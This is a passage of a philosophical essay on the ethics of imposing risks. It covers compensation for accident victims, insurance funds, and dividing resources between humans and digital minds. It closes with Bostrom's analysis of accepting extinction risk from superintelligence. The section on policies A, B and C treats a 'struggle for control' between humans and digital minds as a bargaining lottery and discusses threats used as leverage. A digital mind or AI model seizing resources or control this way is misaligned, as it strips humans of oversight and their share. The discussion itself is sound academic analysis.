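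The repair is very strict. If one person, Carl, is unaffected by the scheme and stays at 8, we can describe somebody as "Carl if the scheme succeeds, and Ann if it fails". This person's prospects are 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4, which is below 8, so even shared fate no longer passes. It is hard to believe that the 1,000 lose a good reason to take their gamble because Carl exists. A contractualist might do better to reject some descriptions openly on moral grounds. "The person with the trait" picks someone out by the reason she will lose, but the description involving Carl and Ann contains nothing that either of them could complain about. Mahtani is right that this is a moral judgment, and anyone who defends a scheme by appeal to prospects should be prepared to make it.

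### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

In the cases so far, everyone has had the same evidence. But real people often accept the same gamble because they believe different things. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls their agreement spurious when they share a preference but not the reasons for it.

Suppose Ann and Bob are each at 8. Under a proposed bet, Ann rises to 10 and Bob falls to 2 if the summer is wet, and the reverse happens if it is dry. Ann is 90% sure that it will be wet, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be dry. Each therefore expects

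0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

and both want the bet. But one of them is certain to end at 2, and their total well-being is certain to fall from 16 to 12. No probability of rain could make the bet good for both. Ann needs it to be above 75% and Bob needs it to be below 25%.

Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some inhabitants want it because they expect it to sweep away their old way of life, which they dislike. The others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without changing that way of life. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge if everyone agrees. Mongin thinks that their agreement gives it no reason to build, because an outside observer can rely only on people's reasons, and these reasons conflict. He does not apply this to political decisions, where a vote may have authority whatever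 the voters' reasons. An actual vote for a risky scheme may therefore have an authority that a forecast of people's preferences would lack.

The members of the worked scheme all accept the same 10% risk, so their agreement is not spurious in this way. It could easily be spurious if, for example, each of the 1,000 privately believed her own risk was only 2%. Their estimates would then add up to 20 losers, though everyone knew there would be 100. Officials who wanted to cite people's willingness to join would need to check for this.

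Mongin considers respecting unanimity only when people also agree about the probabilities and about how good the outcomes are, but he doubts that even this is enough. He imagines an urn with many black balls and few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. If 10% of the balls are white and both people draw white, each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other drew black, and so a 90% chance that the number of white balls drawn is odd.

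They are now offered a version of shared fate in which both rise from 8 to 10 if the number is odd and both fall to 2 if it is even. Each expects 9.2 and accepts. But a person who had drawn black would have expected only 2.8 and refused. An official who hears both accept can therefore work out that both drew white, that the number is even, and that the scheme will certainly reduce both to 2. If they had heard each other's answers before signing, they would have worked this out too and refused.

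## 2015 to 2025: Paying for a risk and paying those who lose

Better information can save people from a bad gamble, but no test can reveal whom falling aircraft debris will hit. In Endörfer's example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who does not fly, is tilling his field under the flight path when a piece of debris hits him. He could not have avoided it, and he loses his left arm. As before, ten million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, so about ten will be injured this way.

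Suppose that full compensation for losing an arm is $1,000,000, twice Endörfer's figure, so that the equivalent advance payment is $1 per person. Either arrangement costs about $10 million, but with the advance payment, Jeb receives only $1 for the arm he loses.

If $1 was a fair price for the risk, it is not obvious that anyone owes Jeb more. Posner would have said that the airlines had paid him in advance. The philosopher David McCarthy reached a similar conclusion from a theory of rights. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend this theory against legal critics. On this theory, we each have a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us, and anyone who infringes it owes us compensation for the risk. They can pay us the expected cost of the harm, or guarantee to pay for the whole harm if it happens. Under the guarantee,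 Jeb's neighbour, whom the debris missed, would receive no money, but McCarthy would say that she was fully compensated too, because the guarantee was worth as much as the expected cost of the harm. By the same reasoning, $1 gives Jeb everything he is due for the risk, so anything more he is owed must be for the injury to his arm.

### Why the victims should have the money

Kumar thinks Jeb could not reasonably reject a principle that permits commercial flights, provided it requires due care and gives anyone who suffers harm a claim to compensation. Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, argues that everyone who benefits from a risk should share the cost of compensating its victims, and that this is a reason for social insurance. Passengers in general would then contribute, not only the airline whose plane shed the part.

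It is puzzling that Kumar, who measures complaints by people's prospects, requires any payment. A one-in-a-million risk is a much smaller burden than never being able to fly, so flights seem permissible even if Jeb gets nothing. Endörfer finds an answer in Cai's claim that we can reject a principle if another would secure a similar benefit at a lower risk. Inspecting the planes lowers Jeb's risk by making injury less likely, and guaranteeing compensation lowers it by making an injury less bad for him. If the guarantee is affordable, he can reject a principle that permits flights without it.

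In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) sets a stricter standard. He thinks regulators should permit a risky activity only if it leaves nobody with worse prospects. The Amish gain nothing from air travel, so under this standard travellers must compensate them for its risks, perhaps through lower taxes or more money for their schools.

These arguments show that Jeb should get something, but they do not show that it should be $1,000,000. Before the accident, a certain $1 has the same expected value as the guarantee, and a certain $2 has a higher one. Endörfer builds his callousness objection on this:

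1. Ex ante contractualists judge a method of payment only by its effect on people's prospects.
2. A small payment to everyone can improve each person's prospects as much as a guarantee of full compensation, or more.
3. So nobody could reasonably reject the small payment in favour of the guarantee.
4. But it would be callous to tell Jeb that his small payment had settled the matter, when paying him in full would have been easy.
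5. So ex ante contractualism is wrong about what we owe him.

The objection does not assume that the airline wronged Jeb, which matters because people dispute whether a blameless party has to pay. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* argues against the general thesis that whoever infringes a right must compensate for the costs, partly because of cases in which the infringer is blameless. An airline that had taken every precaution could use this argument against McCarthy, but less easily against Cai, who asks people to pay because they benefit from the risk.

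### Aid, fear and caution

Kumar observes that people have a general duty to help one another when they can do so at little cost, so whoever finds Jeb in his field must stop the bleeding and get him to a hospital. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only emergency care, Jeb still lacks a good prosthesis and the income he can no longer earn. If it extends to full compensation, then even ex post contractualists, who measure complaints by how people actually fare, can permit air travel, and ex ante contractualists lose their main argument against the ex post view. But an ex ante contractualist could accept a duty of full compensation, and so avoid treating Jeb callously, while admitting that the two theories agree about injuries that money can repair.

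Cai also argues that a guarantee reduces fear. Endörfer doubts that many people worry about one-in-a-million risks, and thinks a slightly larger payment could make up for any anxiety. He responds similarly to the point that cautious people would prefer the guarantee, saying that a normally cautious person would give it up for enough money, such as $10,000. He answers the objection that this costs more in total by saying that contractualists may not add up many small burdens.

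With his figures, however, the burdens are not so small. Paying $10,000 to each of ten million people would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 for each of 100 million passengers. Fully compensating the victims would cost about $5 million, or five cents per passenger. But Endörfer does not need payments as large as $10,000. If $5 were enough to overcome most people's caution, each passenger would pay 50 cents, which is hardly grounds for a serious complaint.

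Ex ante contractualists can still give a better reply than Endörfer allows by appealing to caution. A million dollars does a great deal for a farmer who has just lost an arm, while ten million people would barely notice an extra dollar each. So if we measure prospects in well-being instead of money, the guarantee is the better prospect for everyone at the same cost, and Jeb can reject the small payment after all. Endörfer can restore the objection by raising the payment until people would sensibly prefer it. But the higher the payment, the less callous it seems to hold someone to it, at least if he chose it himself.

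This reply does not help with the worked scheme, because its numbers already measure well-being. Suppose that in drawn losers the 900 winners could transfer well-being to the 100 losers without waste. If each winner gave up two-thirds of a unit, the losers would return to 8 and the winners would keep about 9.33. Each person's prospects beforehand would be

0.9 × 9.33 + 0.1 × 8 ≈ 9.2

which is exactly what they were without the transfer. Ex ante contractualists therefore have no reason to prefer a scheme that leaves nobody worse off than before to one that ruins 100 people. If the transfer wasted a little, so that each winner had to give up 0.8, everyone's prospects would fall to 9.08, and they would have to prefer leaving the losers at 2. Endörfer's objection is more damaging here than in Jeb's case.

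### Flying with a guarantee

Ex post contractualists still have to answer Ashford's objection that their theory would ban air travel. *The Luckless and the Doomed* had already defended the theory against the charge that it forbids too much. Endörfer replies that the critics forget about compensation. If Jeb receives enough to make up for his arm, the largest remaining burden falls on the people who would lose the benefits of flying if it were banned, so the theory permits air travel.

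This argument does not require full compensation. In drawn losers, again assuming transfers without waste, the winners could raise each loser to 6.5 by giving up half a unit each. Losers would then be 1.5 below where they started and winners 1.5 above, so the complaints for and against adopting the scheme would balance. More generous compensation would tip the balance in favour of the scheme. But a loser at 6.5 could ask why the winners should not restore her to 8, since each of them would lose only another sixth of a unit. Even at 8, she could ask for an equal share of the gains, which would put everyone at 9.2. She would gain 1.2, and each winner would lose about 0.13. If we compare only individual burdens, it is hard to see why compensation should stop at making up the loss.

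Alm (2007), in *Contractualism, Reciprocity, Compensation*, raises a related doubt about theories like Scanlon's. He argues that they cannot accommodate the requirement that duties to compensate be proportionate to the value of the actions that gave rise to them. Comparing burdens may therefore explain why the losers should get something, but not how much, whichever moment we choose for the comparison.

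Full payment does not excuse all conduct, either. Endörfer imagines people being allowed to aim a revolver with five rounds in its six chambers at someone's legs and pull the trigger once, provided they pay for any injury. This would be wrong however much they paid. He explains that we can reject some conduct for what it involves, such as a threat to our autonomy, and not just for its results. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, makes a similar point with a bully who repeatedly violates someone's rights and pays in full each time. The bully seems to have accepted a price for mistreating the victim, which does not show respect.

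In staged taking, paying the 100 people enough to return them to 8 would remove each person's complaint of 6. The officials would still have taken their homes and savings without asking. That is much less serious than leaving them destitute, but anyone who thinks people should decide what happens to their own property will think it wrong.

### Buying cover with the payment

An advance payment seems less harsh if Jeb could have used it to buy insurance. At a fair price, $1 buys a policy that pays $1,000,000 if a one-in-a-million accident happens, so he could have used his payment to buy the guarantee. If he understood the risk and chose to keep the dollar, he is partly responsible for having no compensation. The reply is most convincing where Endörfer makes the advance payment large, because someone who received $10,000 could spend about a dollar on full cover and keep the rest.

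The argument that people can use the advance payment to buy insurance is less convincing when the payment is only $1. An insurer has to sell and administer its policies, so it could not offer this one for a dollar, and few people would spend an evening looking for it. Infants under the flight path cannot buy insurance, and some adults may have religious objections to it. The airlines could avoid these difficulties by buying one policy that covered everybody. Endörfer notes that compensating victims already works like insurance for which somebody else pays the premium. If the advance payment is acceptable because people can exchange it for cover, it is hard to see why the airlines should not provide the cover directly.

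Morgan-Knapp considers how to do this. Suing for negligence would not help Jeb, because nobody was negligent. The law could make companies pay regardless of fault, but a company might go bankrupt or move its risky business into a subsidiary with few assets. He therefore suggests that companies pay into a fund in advance, in proportion to the risks they impose. In *Regarding a Risk‐Pooling System of compensation*, Song (2019) defends a similar system and expects it to reduce information costs and encourage companies to be careful.

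Handfield and Pisciotta illustrate such a fund with ten drivers, each of whom imposes a 5% risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Every driver owes nine payments of $10, and anyone who suffers an injury receives $200. Drivers contribute according to the risk they imposed, so a driver pays no more if she happens to hit someone, and victims are compensated according to their injuries. The airlines could likewise contribute $1 for every person under a flight path, and the fund could pay Jeb $1,000,000.

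The fund would need a reserve, because ten is only the expected number of victims. If the accidents are independent, $10 million would be too little about 42% of the time, but $20 million only about 0.2% of the time. Because so many people face separate risks, a modest reserve is almost certain to be enough.

### When the loss is death

No policy can do the same for a person who dies. A payout might provide for her children, which could matter a lot to her, but it would not restore what she lost. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a case of McCarthy's in which scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor, Jones, to radiation that slightly raises her risk of an incurable cancer. If the scientists wait to see whether she develops it, any sum they pay will probably be insufficient. But she might have accepted the small risk beforehand for some payment, and she can still enjoy money now. Morgan-Knapp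 agrees that if people who gain nothing from an activity face a risk of almost instant death, only a benefit in advance can improve their prospects.

The insurance reply therefore fails for deaths, but so does part of the callousness objection. Jeb could complain that the airlines had withheld money that would have made up for his loss, but Jones's family could not, because no sum could make up for his death.

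This also makes it harder to say what a fair advance payment would be. For Jeb's arm we can divide $1,000,000 by a million, but no amount fully compensates for death, so we have no sum to divide. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest paying Jones whatever would have induced her to accept the exposure if the scientists had negotiated with her first. The size of the payment then depends on hypothetical consent. Hayenhjelm argues that even perfect knowledge of someone's preferences is not enough to infer her consent, because it is up to her to decide when she knows enough to agree. We may be able to work out what payment Jones would have accepted, but this does not show that she consented to the exposure.

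Poor people may also accept less money to bear a risk. Morgan-Knapp admits that companies would find it cheaper to put risks on the poor, because a given sum does more for a poor person than for a rich one. He thinks governments should correct historical injustice through the overall distribution of resources, and need not do so in every decision about risk. A family living beside a gas well could reasonably answer that they bear the risk now, whether or not the government ever corrects the injustice.

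Endörfer treats death as a harm that nobody can compensate, so his ex post contractualism becomes demanding again. He still permits ambulances to ignore some traffic rules. If doing so kills one pedestrian but saves two patients who would otherwise die, the worst complaints on each side are equal, and the second patient breaks the tie. But if the debris kills Jeb and the travellers stand to lose only convenience and holidays, Endörfer concludes that the flights must stop. He suggests that perhaps we should not send planes over people's homes.

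He limits this ban to foreseeable deaths, and he explains foreseeability in two ways that are not equivalent. In the first, each of n people faces a risk of about 1/n. In the second, the probability that somebody dies is close to one. If n people face independent risks of 1/n, the probability of at least one death is only about 63%. The difference hardly matters in Jeb's case, because with ten expected deaths the probability is over 99.99%. It would matter for many smaller activities, and Fried's vaccine example shows how awkward it is if a programme becomes wrong only when enough villages join. Changing the flight paths might be a reasonable demand, but the same reasoning would forbid lorries to deliver anything less important than a life. Compensation answers Ashford's objection for injuries that money can repair, but the objection remains nearly as strong for deaths.

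### When all the policyholders lose together

Insurance also depends on some policyholders not losing. Suppose that in drawn losers each of the 1,000 people pays a premium of 0.6 units into a common fund, again treating well-being as transferable. The fund pays 6 of its 600 units to each of the 100 losers, who end at 7.4, while the winners keep 9.4. The same policy would work for hidden losers, as long as the insurer could not identify the carriers and refuse to cover them.

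In shared fate, the expected claims are also 600 units, but there are either no claims or 1,000 claims of 6. When everyone loses, the fund can pay only a tenth of what it owes. Each person gets back the 0.6 she paid in and ends at 2, as if she had never bought insurance. A higher premium would not help, because each person would still get back only her own money.

Morgan-Knapp suggests making companies buy bonds large enough to cover the worst possible damage. The money stays available for victims, and the companies get back whatever the victims do not need, with interest. This works if the disaster cannot reach the money. For shared fate, someone other than the 1,000 would have to hold 6,000 units in reserve and still be able and willing to pay after the scheme had failed.

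## 2020 to 2026: Dividing resources between humans and digital minds

The digital minds that receive the 1,000 people's former holdings are obvious candidates to hold such a reserve, since they might still be rich after every human had fallen to 2. But if their well-being matters as much as a human's, officials can't treat them merely as a source of funds, because they have claims of their own, which might be very strong.

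### How a digital mind could get more from less

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which a digital mind might get more well-being out of resources than a human does. The simplest is that it might need fewer resources to stay alive. In their example, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains digital minds for a combined 120 months. Digital minds might also be able to feel greater pleasure. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could also create a mind whose desires are very easy to satisfy, such as one that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars.

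Mathers, writing for Arb Research, raises eleven objections in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. One is that the first item on Shulman and Bostrom's list, the ease of copying software, shows only that digital minds may become numerous. A billion of them could have more well-being than humanity without getting more from each unit of resources. Another is that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. A hedonist could still call that an excellent life, but not someone who thinks a good life needs a balance of friendship, knowledge and other goods.

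Caviola and Saad asked experts what share of all digital well-being, ten years after the first digital mind is created, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for well-being. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was 0%. Some respondents doubted that engineers could build such minds so soon or that companies would have a reason to, and others questioned whether the comparison with humans was meaningful.

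These answers count only against individual minds with a far greater capacity for well-being than a human's. The question did not cover a digital mind with exactly a human's capacity and 1/120 of the upkeep, which would also be a super-beneficiary. The same experts' median estimates suggest that digital minds could collectively have the capacity for well-being of a billion humans within five years of the first one.

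### Three policies and a lottery

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing everything there is:

- Policy A gives 100% of resources to humans.
- Policy B gives 100% to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being, would prefer B but lose only about 0.01% of its value under C. Humans would ordinarily prefer A, but Shulman and Bostrom think they may find C at least 90% as desirable, because digital minds would make the economy much richer. If the economy grew to, say, a million times its present size, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's entire economy.

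We can see why C appeals in advance by scoring each side's best option at 100 and its worst at 0, and assuming the 90% is accurate.

| Policy | Value to humans | Value on the total view |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 |
| C | 90 | 99.99 |

Suppose that without an agreement there will be a struggle for control, which ends in A with probability p and in B otherwise. This lottery is worth 100p to humans and 100(1 − p) on the total view. Humans do better with C if

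100p < 90, that is, if p is below 90%

and the total view favours C if

100(1 − p) < 99.99, that is, if p is above 0.01%.

Both sides therefore prefer C to the lottery whenever the probability of A is between 0.01% and 90%. At even odds, the lottery is worth 50 to each side, while C is worth 90 to humans and 99.99 to digital minds. However, humans who were 95% sure of winning the struggle would do better to reject C.

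The result depends heavily on the figure of 90. Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom never spell out the argument for it, and presumes they mean that extra resources make little difference to people who are already very well off. Bostrom had suggested in an earlier article that future technology might offer humans new and expensive ways of reaching very high well-being. If human well-being rises with the square root of resources, a share of 0.01% is worth only 1 to humans, since the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01. They then prefer C only if their chance of getting A is below 1%. If well-being rises in direct proportion to resources, C is worth 0.01 to them, and they prefer it only if that chance is below 0.01%. On the total view, C is better only if the chance is above 0.01%, so in this case C is never better both for humans and on the total view.

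Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, published in 2025, reaches a similar conclusion about trade between moral views. In its hopeful example, one group turns the Milky Way into a pleasant version of ordinary life while total utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, so each side gets nearly everything it wanted. But such gains are unlikely when both sides value resources in proportion to their quantity. Forethought adds that great wealth may push people towards such preferences, because the rich have already met the wants that are easy to satisfy. C could therefore be worth 90 by the standards of the people who agree to it but much less by the standards of the rich people it creates.

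A party to the bargain can also get better terms by making the other side's alternative worse. Suppose someone credibly threatens to replace B with a future so miserable for humans that it scores −100. An even chance of that future or A is worth 0 to humans, so almost any offer improves their prospects. They would agree, just as Dworkin's poker player would have accepted any rule to get a game, but their agreement would not help to show that the terms were fair. Being better than a lottery helps to justify a bargain only if the other side was entitled to leave people facing that lottery.

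### Carrying out the compromise

The table gives humanity a single score. C could leave every human at 90, or nine in ten at 100 and the tenth at 0, which also averages 90. If life today is worth 30 on this scale, everyone gains 60 in the first version, and there are no losers who are owed a justification. The second version ruins one person in ten, as the worked scheme does, and is harder to excuse because there would be so much to share.

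Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest three possible minimum shares: everybody gets at least a fantastically good life, everybody gets at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or existing humanity controls something like 10% of everything. They think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. For eight billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of the human share under C. So if a version of C ruined some people, the cause would be how humans divided their share, not its size. On the total view, giving humans 10% would sacrifice much more value, and that bargain would be better than the lottery only if humans had more than a 10% chance of getting A.

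Officials could also give digital minds nearly everything without taking anyone's home. Bostrom and Shulman point out that most of the resources in question are in outer space, even counting only the solar system. Staged taking was objectionable because officials had to take away what 100 known people owned, and C need not involve that.

It is harder to say whether the two sides may keep to C later. Once super-beneficiaries exist, a total utilitarian has a reason to transfer the last 0.01% to them as well, even though humans would perish. Frick's decomposition test would forbid this, since nobody could justify it to the humans at the time. But the test also applies to what officials do to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make owners erase obsolete minds often and replace them with newer ones. Suppose one of these minds, fully mature but only a few weeks old,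 asks for a little energy to keep running, and officials refuse because the energy belongs to the human share. The mind loses its life so that some human can avoid a small loss in a very comfortable one. If we compare complaints one to one, the mind should get the energy, and so should the next one that asks.

Limiting how many minds anyone may create would prevent many of these conflicts. A basic income shows why some such limit is necessary. Suppose a human needs 120 units a year to live, a digital mind needs 1, and a society has one human and 999 digital minds. A budget of 1,119 units would just support them all. But if everyone gets the same stipend, each receives about 1.12 units and the human starves. Shulman and Bostrom fear that equal treatment would require this. Mathers replies that many states pay disability benefits that other citizens cannot claim, and few people call that unfair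 discrimination. This is a good answer to the question of unequal stipends, but it protects the human only while the number of claimants stays fixed. If the number of digital minds doubles and the budget does not grow, the 120 units that keep the human alive could keep 120 digital minds running instead.

Shulman and Bostrom judge whether a restriction on digital minds is fair by asking whether we would accept the same rule for minds that are not digital. Under their two principles of non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their minds run on and however they came into existence. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would surely make prospective parents post a bond or obtain a permit, so they may ask the same of digital minds that can copy themselves.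 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that giving each AI instance one vote would give most power to whichever beings copied themselves fastest. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes duplicates might have to share her vote with them.

Whether C favours humans depends on how many digital minds there are. With 999 digital minds for each human, a digital mind gets about ten times as much as a human. With 9,999, the shares are equal, and with a million, a human gets about a hundred times as much as a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom compare this privilege to the support that societies give the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. Support for disabled people is a good precedent for meeting expensive needs, but what C might give humans is closer to support for the royal family, which is a much less persuasive precedent.

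Mathers also observes that the principle about what minds run on is weaker than it sounds. Someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness can accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have interests.

### Minds built to agree

An arrangement that protects humans would be more stable if most digital minds wanted to preserve it, and their designers might be able to ensure that they did. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to engineer minds so that they consent. Many people would object to parents who edited their children's genes to make them devoted and obedient. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between that case and digital minds. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, whereas a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper inclinations that conflict with the implanted ones,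 while a designer might be able to build a digital mind without that conflict.

The second difference may make the digital mind's life happier, but it also makes its consent less informative. When ordinary people accept a gamble, their agreement is some evidence that the terms are good for them, because they would probably have refused bad ones. A mind built to agree would have accepted bad terms just as readily. Hypothetical consent has the same problem, because somebody could design a mind that would have agreed to almost any arrangement. Enoch's requirement of deep commitments doesn't exclude such minds, because the implanted preference might be central to the mind's life and the mind might fully endorse it.

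In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Chomanski thinks that creating servants with humanlike moral status may well be immoral, but that criminal law should not forbid it, except perhaps where the servants are extremely servile. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to give an AI specific motivations, but they warn that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass. They would also avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that companies might train AI systems to deny being sentient, whether or not they are.

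A wish to leave humans 0.01% of everything is much milder than a wish to serve them, and a mind with that wish could still spend its life on its own projects. The best defence of creating such minds is that the terms would be fair even to a mind without the implanted wish. The wish would then help to keep the peace, but the fairness of the terms would be what justifies them. Building minds that accept unfair terms does not justify those terms.

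### When digital minds have something to lose

In the shared fate case, all humans gain or lose together, so none gains from another's loss and the full-information argument is inconclusive. Digital minds, however, might do well when humans do badly. Suppose there are as many digital minds as humans and everyone is at 8. If the scheme succeeds, the digital minds supply part of the resources that make humans richer, but if it fails, they keep everything.

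| | Without the scheme | Scheme succeeds (90%) | Scheme fails (10%) | Expected with the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each human | 8 | 10 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Each digital mind | 8 | 6 | 30 | 8.4 |
| The two multiplied | 64 | 60 | 60 | |

Everyone's prospects are better with the scheme, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. But an official who adds up the logarithms of people's well-being would reject it if she knew it would succeed, and also if she knew it would fail. Her rule accepted drawn losers. Here it ranks outcomes by the product of the two levels of well-being, which is 60 with the scheme in either case and 64 without it. She knows this in advance, so the full-information argument implies that she should reject the scheme now. Shared fate was exempt from that argument only because we had left out the digital minds.

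The digital minds could promise the humans some of their 30 if the scheme failed. If well-being could pass between them without loss, each digital mind might give up 3 and raise a human from 2 to 5. The digital minds would still expect 8.1, and the product would rise to 135. But super-beneficiaries get more well-being than humans do from the same resources, so a digital mind may have to give up a lot of well-being to help a human a little. If digital minds lost ten units for every one a human gained, giving up 3 would raise each human only to 2.3. The product would be about 62, and the official would still reject the scheme.

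Some digital claimants might not appear in such a table. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system with no experiences could still be a person in Rawls's political sense if it had the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. They do not think current systems have these capacities, but believe we may soon be able to design systems that do. On a view that ties well-being to experience, such a person would have no level of well-being to compare under the ex ante Pareto principle, yet it could still make claims of justice. They doubt that we could simply give it the same rights as a human, since it would differ from us in what makes it the same person over time, what it needs to go on existing and its reasons for cooperating.

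### Minds that do not exist yet

Most of the minds that C would benefit do not exist when humans are deciding whether to adopt it. The ex ante Pareto principle compares each person's prospects under the available options, but a mind that will exist only under C has no level of well-being under A. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, asks what a chance of non-existence is worth to an individual, and calls this "the risky existential question". If non-existence counts as 0, a 1% chance of a life at well-being level 5 is worth 0.05, and every possible mind with such a chance gains from the scheme. Thomas finds that some answers of this kind, combined with a veil of ignorance, lead to general forms of total utilitarianism. But if we can't compare life with non-existence, we can't say what such a chance is worth.

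Counting possible minds also makes unanimity very hard to reach. If designers can build only one of two kinds of mind, each plan would deny every possible mind of the other kind its chance to exist, so neither plan could be better for everyone. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) argues that a veil of ignorance cannot work if it has to cover the infinite set of possible people who will never exist. Nebel, in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, rejects an egalitarian answer that Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey gave for choices of this kind and instead proposes a form of priority for the worse off.

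We could avoid these difficulties by counting only those who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Mathers replies that one can reject the strict version and still hold that creating happy beings is morally neutral. Shulman and Bostrom are right, however, that the difficulty disappears once the minds exist, because they then have interests like anyone else. A plan can therefore be better for everyone who counts when it is adopted but not for everyone who counts a year later, even if no risk has turned out badly, because officials must by then justify it to the new minds too.

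Suppose we include digital minds, and there will be 999 of them for each human. Harsanyi's impartial chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, then has a one in a thousand chance of being human. Imagine a policy that lowers every human's welfare from 8 to 2. The chooser accepts it if each digital mind gains more than 6/999, or about 0.006. Every actual human would expect to lose 6, so the ex ante Pareto principle does not support the policy. A follower of Rawls's maximin rule would reject it if the digital minds were already above 2.

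The verdict also depends on how we count copies. If the 999 digital minds are copies of one mind and we treat them as a single individual, the chooser has an even chance of being human, and the required gain rises from 0.006 to 6. If we count each copy separately, anyone who can make copies can change what the impartial chooser prefers.

We also cannot be sure which systems to include. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* defines digital minds by observable traits, because it is easier to tell which systems look like moral patients (beings that matter morally for their own sake) than which ones are. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that the 999 have any well-being. Someone who maximises expected total well-being then requires each of them to gain about 0.03 if they do have it, because 0.2 × 999 × 0.03 is about 6. But the impartial chooser faces an 80% chance that humans are the only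 beings she could be. That gives her an expected loss of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and each digital mind would have to gain about 24 to make up for it. Rankings by total and average well-being agree when the population is fixed, but here the required gains differ by a factor of 800.

### A human share that nobody has to agree to

In 2024, the philosopher Frank Hong proposed a theory that gives humans a share of resources without relying on consent or bargaining power. He begins with a problem for theories that judge outcomes only by well-being. If ten super-beneficiaries replace one happy human, and each has a hundred times as much well-being, then total and average well-being both rise, as does a total that gives extra weight to the worse off. If each replacement is an improvement, we should continue until no humans are left.

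Hong blocks this conclusion by giving priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals, a view he calls group prioritarianism. If Wₕ is the total well-being of humans and Wₛ that of super-beneficiaries, the value of an outcome is

g(Wₕ) + g(Wₛ)

where g is a function that rises more slowly as a group becomes better off. Suppose super-beneficiaries are k times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being. The table gives the share of resources that humans should receive under three choices of g, the last of which is the function that rejected drawn losers.

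| Function g | Human share if k is 1,000 | Human share if k is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of W | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Natural logarithm of W | 50% | 50% |
| −1/W | 97% | 99% |

With square roots, the best division gives super-beneficiaries k times as much as humans, so, as Hong notes, a k of 10,000 produces almost exactly policy C. The theory also avoids the difficulty of carrying out a compromise later, because once both groups exist, its best division does not depend on how they came to exist or what anyone agreed beforehand.

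But the human share can be almost nothing or almost everything depending on g, and Hong does not settle which function is right. The share also depends on what counts as a group. If the digital minds formed ten groups instead of one, humans would get one eleventh under the logarithm, or about 9%, instead of half. Hong suggests that the groups that matter are those that help explain large differences in well-being. This criterion would separate humans from super-beneficiaries, but it might also separate many kinds of digital mind from one another.

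He adds that we cannot rank populations as better or worse if they contain different groups, so that his theory gives no reason to create new groups. He admits the unwelcome consequence that if people formed a new group by oppressing some of their neighbours, we could not rank the result as worse under his theory.

The theory also gives no protection to the humans who lose under the worked scheme. In its simplest form, it ranks outcomes using only each group's total well-being. A thousand humans at 9.2 have a total of 9,200, as do 900 humans at 10 and 100 at 2, so the two outcomes rank equally.

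## 2024 to 2026: Risking everyone's death for the chance of much longer lives

Humans benefit from a bargain over resources only if they live to enjoy their share. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for the possible benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He considers only the interests of people now alive and sets aside several subjects he thinks important but hard to handle, including the moral status of digital minds.

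Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, whereas opponents of building superintelligence often compare building it to Russian roulette. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease soon will. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence might improve medicine that much, or it might kill everybody. The gamble is therefore much like shared fate, except that people who decline it will die anyway.

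### Forty years or 1,400

Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years or so on average. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it now raises life expectancy if

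(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

If success gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

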